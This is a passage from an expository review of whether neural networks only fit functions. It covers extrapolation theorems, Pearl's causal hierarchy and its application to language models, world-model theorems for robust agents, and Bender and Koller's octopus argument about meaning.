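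These results support the elephant remark for training data, but they don't show that networks merely memorise real data. The same family of functions and the same training procedure gave 86% in one case and chance in the other, so the size of the family explains neither result. Architecture also matters. Four designs trained without the usual aids against overfitting all matched the true training labels perfectly, but they scored 86%, 76%, 52% and 51% on the test photographs.

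*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) reports that training a network on random labels can help it learn from new images afterwards, although under some conditions it hurts.

The number of parameters is a poor measure of a model's flexibility. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, recall that the family of curves sin(αx) has unlimited capacity with only one parameter. By adjusting α, one can sort any number of suitably placed points into two groups in any way. Adding parameters to a network can also improve its predictions. In a pattern called double descent, test error falls, rises as the network becomes just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again as the network grows further.

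If many functions fit the data perfectly, something must select among them. Zhang and colleagues show that gradient descent does this for linear models. Suppose the model is y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and the only example has inputs (1, 2) and output 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly. Gradient descent that starts at (0, 0) can only move the weights along the direction (1, 2), so it stops at w₁ = 1, w₂ = 2, which has the smallest sum of squares of all the solutions. Researchers have proposed that deep networks are similarly biased toward simple functions, and that this is why they predict well.

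Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that such preferences may exist, but they know of no theorem connecting the simplicity of the one function that training selects to good prediction. The newer accounts rely on that connection, while the classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole family of functions. In the two-weight example, the preference for small weights leads to wrong predictions if the true weights are (5, 0). What counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe the function. The preference therefore helps only if it suits the task, and whether it does is a fact about the world that can't be established by mathematics alone.

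### Outside the training range

The random-label experiments concern new cases from the same distribution. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied predictions outside that distribution. Any finite network of rectified linear units computes a function with finitely many linear pieces, so its graph eventually becomes straight in every direction. Xu and colleagues proved how quickly predictions approach a straight line for networks with one inner layer that are infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. Along any direction from the origin, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and its difference from that constant shrinks in proportion to one over the distance.

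In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, predictions became linear almost immediately outside the training range, where a linear fit always explained more than 99% of their variation. The networks failed outside that range on squares, cosines and square roots. They did well on linear rules, provided the training data covered every direction from the origin. Errors grew when an input always had the same sign in the training data or was constant, like the last binary digit in Marcus's experiment with even numbers.

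To extrapolate a curved rule, a network needs the right nonlinearity built in before training. When Xu and colleagues replaced rectified linear units with units that square their input, two-layer networks extrapolated a quadratic correctly, but four-layer networks did not, because repeated squaring produces higher powers.

Finding the shortest route on a road map is a less artificial example. The standard algorithm updates the distance from the start to each town by the rule

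new distance = minimum over neighbouring towns of (neighbour's distance + length of connecting road)

Suppose a town has one neighbour that is 4 kilometres from the start and joined to the town by a 7-kilometre road, and another that is 9 kilometres from the start and joined by a 1-kilometre road. The town's new distance is the smaller of 11 and 10. Repeating this update for every town finds all the shortest distances. Xu and colleagues used graph neural networks, which update each point on a map from its neighbours. When the architecture already took the minimum, the trained part only had to learn addition, and the network extrapolated well to larger maps and to road lengths that were not in the training data. When the architecture took a sum instead, the trained part had to imitate the minimum. That can work within the training range, but the errors outside it were much larger.

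This is good evidence for the deflationary view of plain networks, because they went wrong outside the data even though the rule still held there. The successes fit the structural view's prediction, but people had supplied the difficult part of the rule, as the analyst in the parabola example did by choosing the quadratic family. The theorem leaves open whether a large network can develop a suitable nonlinearity by itself. Xu and colleagues suggest that training on broad unlabelled data might produce one. Their theorem doesn't cover transformers, the architecture of most current language models, which also multiply parts of their input together.

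### Programs are functions too

When critics say that a network only fits a function, defenders of deep learning reply that any program that turns inputs into outputs does too. A table of the sums of all pairs of numbers below 100,000 is a function with ten billion entries. Column addition with carrying is also a function, and it agrees with the table on every pair, but only column addition works for eight-digit numbers. Both fit a function, so fitting a function can't be a reason to expect failure outside the data.

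In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman (2026) makes the much stronger claim that deep learning succeeds because it performs a tractable form of program synthesis. By this he means a search for simple algorithms, built from smaller parts, that explain the data. His model is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal that considers every program consistent with the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. When a reader objected that the post amounted to calling programs fancy curves, Furman agreed that this was almost trivially true. His own claim was the reverse, that a procedure that looks like generic function fitting in fact favours short, structured programs.

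Only this stronger claim would give a reason for trust, since the table of sums is also a program. Freeborn explains the difference using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition, under which a pattern in data is real if some description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts clearly better than chance. The carrying rule meets both conditions, but a memorised table fails the first because it is itself a list of the data.

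*Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* (Fink, 2026) offers some support for a preference of this kind. It proves that adding layers to a certain idealised machine drives the distribution of its outputs towards algorithmic probability, which favours outputs that short programs can produce. With still more depth, the distribution collapses onto the two constant outputs, true and false. The theorem describes a preference for simple outputs across the machine's possible settings, but does not establish what training finds in data.

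A discussion of a 2024 forum post also offers evidence against equating what networks learn easily with what a short program can do. The post, *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, defends the function-fitting description while granting that functions are general enough to include almost anything. A commenter compared two tasks. In the first, the answer depends on whether a few particular bits in a long string contain an odd number of ones, and the data include a little noise. A tiny program solves this, but training has to find out which bits matter. With ten relevant bits among 1,000, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets, and networks need impractical amounts of computation to learn such tasks. The second task is predicting how a protein folds. Scientists searched for decades without finding a short rule for this, but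 networks learned to do it well. Under any notion of simplicity that explains deep learning, the first task has to be complicated and the second simple. Furman calls his own post far from finished research.

### Long computations from repeated steps

A network that runs once performs a fixed number of operations, which limits what it can compute. Running it repeatedly on its own output removes that limit. Suppose a network takes two digits and a carry, and returns a digit and a new carry. It has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs, so its training data can include all of them. A simple loop that applies the network column by column can then add numbers with a million digits. Each step uses an input from the training data, even though almost every complete sum is far outside that data.

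Courtois and colleagues worked through a similar case. For two bits u and v, the sum r(u − v) + r(v − u), where r is the rectified linear function, is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, so two rectified linear units can compute whether a pair contains an odd number of ones. Seven rounds of this operation, each applied to pairs of results from the previous round, compute whether 128 bits contain an odd number of ones.

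Training does not always find such a procedure. Courtois and colleagues built a network with this repeated structure and trained it to output, at every position in a 128-bit string, whether the number of ones so far was odd. Two units per step are enough in principle, but training found the correct solution only with eight or more, unless the network started very close to it. After training on strings with ten ones, the network's error on strings with 20 ones was about one in ten million. A slight change to the architecture stopped the training from converging. With extra layers, the trained network was only approximately right, and its error rose from about 0.001 on strings with ten ones to about 0.01 on strings with 20.

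Language models also run repeatedly on their own output, since each piece of text they produce becomes part of the input for the next. They can write down intermediate results and use them later, so a limit on what a network can do in one pass does not apply to a language model that writes out its working. But small errors accumulate with repetition. If each step is right with probability 0.999, independently of the others, a computation of 1,000 steps is entirely right only 37% of the time. The reliability of a long computation therefore depends on how reliable each step is and on whether the intermediate results stay within the range where the network is reliable.

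### Where the theory stands

No theorem yet predicts which of these cases a large trained network will resemble. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory is emerging, and propose calling it "learning mechanics". They point to five growing bodies of work: simplified problems that researchers can solve exactly, mathematical limits such as infinite width, simple laws for large-scale quantities, theories of the settings that developers choose before training, and behaviours common to many different networks.

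Learning mechanics, the theory Simon and colleagues describe, would make testable numerical predictions about training, but these would mostly concern coarse averages. A law that predicts a network's overall error does not by itself identify the rule the network uses to add two numbers. Simon and colleagues expect learning mechanics to develop together with mechanistic interpretability, the study of how individual trained networks compute their outputs.

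## Proofs about learning causes from associations

The theorems about splines and kernels describe the functions that networks compute, while Pearl's case against deep learning rests on theorems about what a given type of data can establish, whatever method is used to analyse it. In a 2018 interview with Quanta Magazine, he said that associations are not enough for reasoning about interventions, and called this a mathematical fact rather than an opinion. He is right about the mathematics, but whether it applies to a particular network depends on that network's training data.

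### Two machines with the same data

Suppose a machine has two lights, X and Y, each either on (1) or off (0). In the copying model, a fair coin decides X, and Y then matches X with probability 0.9. In the hidden-coin model, no wire runs from X to Y. A fair coin inside the machine decides X, and Y matches that coin with probability 0.9.

Someone who only watches the lights will see the same frequencies in both cases:

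| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

For either machine, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. A network trained to predict Y from X reaches its lowest loss by outputting 0.9 when X is on and 0.1 when X is off. More examples would not help it tell the machines apart.

Now suppose the observer sets X to 1 by hand. Pearl writes this as do(X = 1), which means replacing whatever normally sets X with the constant 1 and leaving every other mechanism unchanged. In the copying model, Y still follows X, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.9. In the hidden-coin model, Y still follows the coin, so the probability is 0.5.

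Counterfactuals are the third level of what Pearl calls the ladder of causation, above associations and interventions. Suppose both lights came on in one run. Even someone who has done every possible experiment on the copying model cannot say whether Y would have come on if X had been off, because the answer depends on how Y comes to differ from X.

Perhaps Y matches X unless a fault, with probability 0.1, reverses it. If both lights are on, there was no fault, so Y would have been off if X had been off. Or perhaps Y copies X with probability 0.8 and is otherwise set by an independent fair coin flip. Y then still matches X with probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, whether or not someone sets X by hand. But in one out of nine runs with both lights on (0.1/0.9), the coin flip turned Y on, so Y would have been on even if X had been off. The probability of this is therefore 0 in the first case and 1/9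 in the second.

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses an invented medical example to show the harm that confusing the levels can do. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Doctors usually give a drug to patients with a certain symptom, which only resistant patients develop. In the records, 74% of treated patients survive, compared with 32% of untreated ones. Yet if everyone took the drug, only the resistant 25% would survive, while 40% would survive if nobody took it. The drug looks good in the records because doctors mostly give it to patients it helps.

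A function fitted to these records predicts survival accurately as long as doctors keep prescribing the same way. It fails if a health ministry orders the drug for everyone. The order is an intervention, and for the fitted function it is also a distribution shift.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues represent whatever produces the data as a structural causal model. The model consists of observed variables, a function for each that computes it from other variables and unobserved influences, and a probability distribution over those influences. Their causal hierarchy theorem assumes finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal loops.

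Under these assumptions, for almost every structural causal model, there is another that predicts all the same associations but a different result for some intervention. There is also almost always one that predicts the same results for all interventions but a different answer to some counterfactual question. Here "almost every" and "almost always" mean that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception.

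When variables depend on each other, their associations never determine the effects of interventions. One can always construct a rival model in which a single hidden cause sets all the variables, as the coin does in the hidden-coin model. The rival reproduces every association, but changing one of the observed variables never affects another.

If the variables look unrelated, a rival model can contain an effect that never shows up in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two fair coins. Patients receive a treatment when the coins match, and they recover when the first coin is heads, so treatment and recovery are unrelated. The rival model adds a rule that treatment also cures patients whose first coin is tails and second coin is heads. This rule never affects the data, because those patients' coins differ and they go untreated. But if doctors treated everyone, the recovery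 rate would rise from 1/2 to 3/4.

In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved a related result using a different notion of size. They showed that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a "meager" set of models, meaning one that is negligibly small in the topological sense.

The theorem still allows causal inference from observations, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a proof of impossibility. But something besides the data has to rule out the rivals. In their review *Causal Inference*, Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) likewise say that causal inference requires assumptions beyond those of associational analysis.

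In the drug example, suppose that the records include each patient's resistance, R, and that researchers know that nothing else affects both prescription and survival. They can then take the survival rate of treated patients in each group and weight it by the group's share of the population:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = Σᵣ P(Y = 1 | X = 1, R = r) P(R = r) = 1 × 0.25 + 0 × 0.75 = 0.25

Everything to the right of the first equals sign is an association, and the result is the correct effect of treating everyone. But the calculation assumes that nothing else affects both prescription and survival, and no number of records could confirm that.

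### From the theorem to neural networks

*The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed that although large networks can approximate any continuous function, this isn't enough for them to learn the right causal model from observations. The paper defined neural causal models, which have a separate network for each variable that takes the variable's direct causes and some random noise as inputs. It proved that for any structural causal model, some neural causal model matches it on all three levels, but that fitting a neural causal model to the associations almost never determines what it will predict about interventions.

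For the machine with two lights, different weights can produce either the copying model or the hidden-coin model. Both models have the lowest possible loss, and adding parameters does not help distinguish them.

Xia and colleagues then let the user supply a causal diagram showing what directly affects what and which variables may share a hidden cause. Their algorithm works out whether the diagram and the observations together determine the effect of an intervention and, if so, estimates the effect by gradient descent. Networks can therefore do sound causal inference, as long as the diagram comes from a source other than the observations.

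This is the best support for the association reading of the curve-fitting claim, but the limit comes from the data, not the method. A statistician using ordinary regression faces the same limit, as does a scientist who can only observe. Pearl recognised this in his 2018 book with Mackenzie. In a passage that Xia and colleagues quote, he says that deep learning systems will never answer questions about interventions "as long as they use only rung-one data" and have no causal model, a condition that the curve-fitting slogan leaves out.

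Many networks do not meet the condition, including those trained on data from randomised trials or by reinforcement learning. Bareinboim and colleagues list reinforcement learning as the typical machine-learning example of the second level.

A network trained only on observations can still give a correct answer, although the theorem shows that this cannot be guaranteed. If the training procedure happened to favour the copying model, the network would be right about every machine that works that way. But more observations of the same kind cannot show that this preference suits the case at hand, just as they could not for the analyst who chose quadratics for the parabola.

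### Text that reports experiments

Language models are the most disputed case, because people write about experiments. Suppose a model's training text includes notes on the hidden-coin machine. In some notes X came on by itself, and in others the writer switched it on. To predict the next word well, the model has to assign a probability of 0.9 to Y being on after the first kind of note and 0.5 after the second. It has then learned the effect of do(X = 1) by fitting a function to associations between sentences, some of which report interventions.

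Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, make the same point about scientific articles and accounts of debugging software. They argue that reading about an experiment instead of performing it does not make its results observational. They reply to Pearl's claim that a system stays on the first level if it only optimises some property of the observed data and makes no reference to the world outside that data. They suggest that explanations written by people could serve as that reference.

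They also tested whether imitation alone can teach an agent how to experiment. In each episode, a simulated agent faced a new system of five variables. The agent had five steps to set variables and see what happened, and then had to make one particular variable as large as possible. The agent learned by copying records of an expert that changed every variable in turn and then chose the best action.

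In all the training systems, D had no effect on E, even indirectly, although the two could be correlated. In the test systems, E depended most strongly on a path through D. The agent still earned close to the maximum reward and matched the expert's choices more closely than simple rules did, including rules based on correlations. Another experiment had ten variables and a cue that marked the five that mattered. The agent experimented on exactly those five, even when the training records contained no experiments on that set.

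These results are consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The training records contained an expert's interventions, and the agent discovered what D does by changing D. In follow-up tests, Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the agent had to intervene on the test system, not just observe it. But the results refute the claim that a system trained by imitation can only repeat the causal relationships in its training data.

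These results give the structural view less support than they might seem to. On the deflationary view, a network is right about a change only if it already has the result of that change, and this agent had seen the result of changing D before it had to use that result. The agent also learned from an unlimited supply of near-perfect demonstrations on small systems without loops, whereas ordinary text is much messier.

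Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters and no training beyond next-word prediction. Each episode described objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. One of these features determined the reward, but the model wasn't told which. It could alter an object to make it unique in one feature, choose it, and find out whether that earned a reward. In a final round it had to pick from several objects, each unique in a different feature. The prompt contained four worked episodes in which only two of the three features ever mattered. Chinchilla could solve episodes in which the third feature mattered, but only when the worked episodes included explanations or reasoning. The researchers had also selected the worked episodes for the prompt by testing which ones gave the best results on the two familiar features.

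### Causal parrots

Pearl once dismissed large models as "castles in the air" with no foundations. Partly in response to that remark, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) wrote *Causal Parrots*, the main reply to optimism about learning causes from text. They accept that language models sometimes answer causal questions correctly, and attribute this to what they call a loophole in the causal hierarchy theorem. Under the theorem, causal conclusions need causal assumptions, but text can state those assumptions outright.

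Given suitable assumptions, a scientist could use measurements from many places to infer that higher altitude causes lower temperatures, while a language model can learn this from a sentence in Wikipedia. Similarly, a country's chocolate consumption has a correlation of about 0.79 with its number of Nobel prizewinners per head, plausibly because national wealth explains both. A model trained on text containing this explanation can correctly answer that eating more chocolate wouldn't produce more prizes, without analysing any data about chocolate.

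Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model gives a correct causal answer, the fact was in its training text and repeating it reduced the training loss. On this account, the models are "causal parrots" that will repeat false causal claims as readily as true ones. Proving the conjecture would require finding the relevant facts in the training data and showing that they are the best answers by the measure used in training. Zečević and colleagues consider this infeasible or extremely difficult, so they only tested how well models answer.

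The table below gives some of their results. One chain question is whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. The word chains use phrases instead of letters, including made-up nouns such as "Quab" and "Blaong". The physics questions describe everyday situations, such as a ball rolling off a table.

| Model | Causal chains (20 questions) | Word chains (15 questions) | Everyday physics (36 questions) |
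|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 20% | 27% | 19% |
| Luminous | 50% | 47% | 11% |
| GPT-3 | 45% | 33% | 61% |
| GPT-4 | 100% | 87% | 92% |

On causal chains, the three older models scored below the 75% that a model would get by always answering yes. When the prompt included worked examples, GPT-3 rose to 100%, OPT to 80% and Luminous to 75%, but Zečević and colleagues found that OPT and Luminous now tended to give the same answer to every question. GPT-4's perfect score on the chains and its score on physics may both be inflated, because an earlier version of the paper was public before GPT-4 was trained.

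The questions with made-up nouns are the most informative. A model cannot recall whether Quab causes Wahrg, because the answer is not in any text. GPT-3 got none of these six questions right, while GPT-4 got all six. GPT-4 must therefore have applied a general pattern to new words, which goes beyond repeating individual facts. However, the pattern is common in text, and following it is closer to logic than to working out the effect of an intervention.

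Zečević and colleagues also asked models to recover known causal diagrams, which requires only recall. GPT-4 did about as badly as the older models. It improved more at combining premises than at recall, the opposite of what one would expect if it mainly repeated its training data.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores are of little use for judging current systems. Even then, scores did not settle the question. Richens and Everitt (2024) note in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that Kıcıman and colleagues had found state-of-the-art accuracy on causal-reasoning benchmarks in 2023, but other researchers disputed whether the models had reasoned causally to achieve it. A correct answer is weak evidence either way when people have already published the answer. Better evidence would come from invented systems like the machine with two lights, where testers know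 exactly what the text contains.

Pearl has come to rely on other arguments. *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research* (Pearl, 2021) contrasts "data fitting" with "data interpreting", in which people combine data with their own models of how the data arise. He grants that evolution may have produced human knowledge from raw experience, but considers it far too slow a method for machine learning. When COVID-19 broke out, data were sparse and unreliable, so decisions had to depend mainly on existing models of how epidemics spread. He adds that people think in terms of cause and effect, so a system has to express its conclusions that way for anyone to use them.

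These are good reasons to give machines causal models, but they do not show that a network cannot acquire one. Pearl has since accepted that text can contain causal information. He still disagrees with defenders of language models about what the models do with that information, and the causal hierarchy theorem cannot resolve that disagreement.

### What success under change requires

Other researchers start from a system's successful behaviour and work out what it must have learned. Richens and Everitt consider an agent whose decision, such as a bet or a diagnosis, doesn't affect its environment. Someone changes the environment and tells the agent how, and the agent has to make a good decision without further training. They proved that if the agent decides optimally for every change in a large set, then in almost all environments its decisions determine the complete causal model of everything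 that affects its payoff.

The machine with two lights shows how the proof works. An agent wins a prize for correctly guessing whether Y is on. The experimenter announces that someone will force Y off with probability q and will otherwise switch X on. In the copying model, Y comes on with probability 0.9(1 − q), so the best guess is "on" until q reaches 4/9 and "off" after that. In the hidden-coin model, Y comes on with probability 0.5(1 − q), so the best guess is "off" for every q above zero. One can therefore calculate P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) from the value of q at which the agent changes its guess. One can reconstruct the whole model by repeating this with other mixtures of changes.

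Richens and Everitt proved that when an agent falls slightly short of the optimum, the error in the reconstructed probabilities is roughly proportional to the shortfall, and weak causal links may go undetected. They also proved the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions after such changes.

Both sides of the curve-fitting debate can use this result. It supports Pearl's view that causal knowledge is indispensable, since an agent without it will fail after some change. It also means that training can produce a robust agent only if the training data and any built-in assumptions together determine the causal structure. But the result applies to any architecture or training method, so it gives no reason to think that a neural network couldn't be a robust agent.

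Training data can also determine the causal structure without a planned experiment. Suppose a disease causes a symptom, and an outbreak raises the number of cases in one city, so the symptom becomes more common there too. Richens and Everitt point out that in such a case even unlabelled data from the changed environment, here a count of symptoms with no diagnoses, can in principle show whether the disease causes the symptom or the symptom causes the disease. A network trained on data from many places may benefit from many such unplanned changes.

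However, the theorem requires the agent to cope with changes to every variable in its environment, a demanding condition that nobody has shown any deployed network to meet. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to agents whose decisions affect their environment. *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation* makes that claim in its title and is cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026).

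"Learned a causal model" also has a limited meaning here, namely that someone could calculate the model from the agent's decisions. An enormous table listing the best decision for each possible change would satisfy the theorem, just as a table of sums gives the same answers as column addition. The theorem therefore does not show that the agent stores the causal model in a usable form.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that act over many steps. Their agent can see the complete state of its environment and receives goals made up of as many as n subgoals in sequence. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From its choices, one can then estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

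√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose pressing a button lights a lamp with unknown probability. The agent must commit to either the goal that the lamp lights at most k times in 100 presses or the goal that it lights more than k times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so the value of k at which its choice changes shows roughly how often the lamp lights.

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the formula limits the error to 0.11 when n = 51 and to 0.03 when n = 501. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the limit at n = 51 is 0.02, twice the probability itself. A capable agent may therefore have learned almost nothing about rare events, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can perform perfectly without learning how its environment works.

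They tested their method on a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The method still recovered the environment's probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became capable of longer sequences of goals.

This kind of world model does not always include causes. Suppose the only available action is to start the two-light machine. An agent can then plan perfectly by knowing how often each combination of lights occurs, without knowing whether X affects Y. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with a changed environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one. So a language model that carries out many unfamiliar tasks could still be wrong about what happens when someone alters the system it is working on.

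*World Models in Pieces* (2026) drops the assumption that an agent is about equally good at everything. It looks for guarantees about individual transitions, based on how well the agent performs on goals that involve each one. An agent might then have an accurate model of some parts of its environment while nothing is guaranteed about the rest. This expresses the patchwork view mathematically, and supporters of that view can use it to predict where an agent's accurate knowledge ends.

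### Simulations and confounded tuning

A simulation starts with some of the causal knowledge that observations cannot provide. Bareinboim and colleagues note that when scientists know the mechanisms, as in Newtonian physics, they can simulate an intervention to find its effect. But if they know only some of the mechanisms and tune the rest of the simulation to observations, the problem of the hidden coin can return.

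Suppose a programmer simulates the temperature in a house. The house loses 200 watts of heat for every degree it is warmer than the air outside, so its temperature settles where the heating supplies as much heat as the house loses. The radiator gives off 2,000 watts. Whenever the residents switch it on, they also light a stove that gives off 1,000 watts. The programmer doesn't know about the stove and tunes the simulated radiator's output to match temperature records. On heated evenings the house is 3,000/200 = 15 degrees warmer than outside, so the programmer concludes that the radiator gives off 3,000 watts.

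If a builder adds insulation that cuts the loss to 150 watts per degree, the simulation predicts a difference of 3,000/150 = 20 degrees. That prediction is correct as long as the residents keep using the radiator and stove together. A network trained only on when the radiator was on and how warm the house became would have no basis for predicting this, because the insulation never changed in its data.

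But if the residents stop lighting the stove, the simulation still predicts a difference of 15 degrees, while the true difference is 2,000/200 = 10 degrees. The decision to heat the house is a common cause of the radiator and the stove being on, so the tuned simulation includes the stove's heat in the radiator's effect. Statisticians call this confounding. Testing the simulation on more evenings wouldn't reveal the error, because the stove would be burning on those evenings too.

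An experiment would reveal the radiator's effect. If the residents tossed one coin to decide whether to turn on the radiator and another for the stove, houses with the radiator on would average 10 degrees warmer than houses with it off. Even a network trained only on the radiator and the temperature would then learn the right effect, and its estimate would be more accurate than that of the simulation that contains the physics.

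## Arguments from training on text alone

Pearl's argument concerns what associations can establish about causes, and critics of language models have made a parallel argument about meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn what the text means, however much text it is trained on.

### The octopus argument

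The argument runs as follows.

1. The meaning of an expression is its relation to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form, which is observable language such as marks on a page or bytes in a file.
3. Form alone does not contain enough information to recover the relation between form and meaning.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is an intention that a speaker can use e to convey. For example, "Open the window!" might be paired with the wish that someone open a particular window. Understanding e means working out i. The first premise is therefore a definition, which they meant to be as general as possible. The second is also true by definition, because they use "language model" only for systems trained only to predict strings. The dispute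 is over the third premise, which they support with a story.

Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

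The octopus can manage small talk, because those messages only have to be coherent. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks. The octopus does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it cannot build the catapult, but it can repeat a compliment that B often gave in similar exchanges. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. According to Bender and Koller, the octopus cannot give a useful answer.

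The octopus story supports two claims. The first, about reference, is that if someone put a coconut and a mango in front of the octopus, it could not tell which was the coconut. The second, about performance, is that the octopus's replies will eventually go wrong. Only the second claim predicts what a model will write, and it is close to the deflationary view because it implies that a model will succeed in familiar exchanges and fail in new ones.

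Bender and Koller tried the bear scenario on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One completion advised punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also cited two 2019 studies of BERT, another early model. Its good score on a test of understanding arguments fell to chance when researchers added examples that negated part of the originals. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, it relied on word overlap and scored well below chance on examples where overlap was misleading. These are failures under distribution shift, but the models are tiny by current standards.

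### Three plus five

In an appendix, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". Four of the five completions gave a number: seven, six, ten and five. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM".

That prediction failed within the year. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, solved two-digit addition problems almost perfectly when the prompt included worked examples.

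This success is weaker evidence for understanding than it may appear. "Three plus five equals eight" is a common string, so a model could complete it from memory, and there are only 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers to memorize. But the failed prediction shows that Bender and Koller misjudged what a model can learn from text alone. A sum relates expressions to one another, and text is full of such relations, so Bender and Koller's third premise is more plausible for coconuts than for numbers.

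Programming languages are a useful test of the premise because the meaning of a program is what it outputs for each input. Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the Java code on the website GitHub, with no compiler and no sample runs. They say it would be ridiculous to ask this model to execute a program, since the code contains no information about how to run it. Colleagues pointed out that GitHub also holds unit tests, short pieces of code that check what a function returns, for example that add(2, 3) equals 5.

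Bender and Koller granted that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from unit tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to identify and interpret them. That condition looks too strong. The expected result in a test, such as 5, is also text to predict, and a model that works out what the function returns will predict it better than a model that does not. Written reports of experiments can supply facts about causes in the same way.

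Bender and Koller also considered whether an enormous amount of text could make up for the missing information. They argued that people constantly form new intentions, so the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a short rule can sometimes replace memorisation. Column addition, for example, works for endlessly many sums and does not depend on what the numerals stand for. An octopus that had found similar rules about sticks, ropes and levers in the messages might give good advice about weapons, even if it could not recognise a stick. Whether ordinary text contains enough information for this is an empirical question that the definition of meaning cannot settle.

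One of Bender and Koller's replies to objections makes their claim about performance harder to test. By 2018, researchers had built translation systems from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller conceded that if such systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might not require understanding. If critics can decide that any task doesn't require understanding once a model succeeds at it, no success can count as evidence against their view.

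Their evidence from child development has a different limitation. Infants learning English can pick up Mandarin sound distinctions from a person who interacts with them, but not from television. This suggests that children need interaction to learn a language, but it does not show that interaction is the only way to learn one, particularly for a system trained on far more words than any child hears.

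### What "stochastic parrot" asserts

Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase that critics now use most, "stochastic parrot", in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published a year after the octopus paper. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper defines a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" that occur in its training text, "according to probabilistic information about how they combine, but without any reference to meaning". Much of the paper is about other problems with large language models, including their environmental impact and biased training data.

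The octopus argument is about what a model can learn, whereas this definition also describes how a model works. Taken literally, it means that a model joins sequences from its training text according to probabilities, without using what the sequences are about. This is a fair description of an n-gram model, an older kind of language model that predicts the next word from counts of short word sequences. But the paper acknowledges big steps from n-gram models to transformers, so the definition may be meant only as the weaker claim that a model predicts likely text from the text before it.

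### How far word counts go

An n-gram model is easy to work through by hand. Suppose "the tired dog" occurs four times in the training text, and "slept" follows it three times. The model then gives "slept" a probability of 3/4 after those words. If "the tired dog" never occurs, the model can instead count what follows "dog" alone, or what follows any three-word phrase that begins with "the" and ends with "dog".

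In *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, Nguyen (2024) measured how closely rules of this kind match a transformer's predictions. Each rule uses up to seven preceding tokens (words or parts of words). It can keep a token, drop it, or let any token stand in its place, which gives 378 rules. Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million parameters on simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and another with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia. For each token in held-out text, he found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's and checked whether both gave the same token the highest probability.

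| | Children's stories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer agrees with the closest of the 378 rules | 79% | 68% |
| Transformer agrees with one fixed counting rule | 57% | 44% |
| Transformer predicts the actual next token | 70% | 55% |

The fixed rule finds the longest run of up to seven preceding tokens that also occurs in the training text and counts which tokens follow it there.

The agreement rates of 79% and 68% are weaker support for the literal parrot claim than they seem, because Nguyen picked each rule after seeing the transformer's prediction, which can produce high agreement by itself. If ten rules each agreed with a transformer 40% of the time, independently, at least one of them would agree in 99% of cases. Nguyen's method is stricter than this example because the chosen rule has to match the transformer's probabilities as a whole. He also measured the distance between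 the two sets of probabilities, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). For the stories, the average distance fell from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven.

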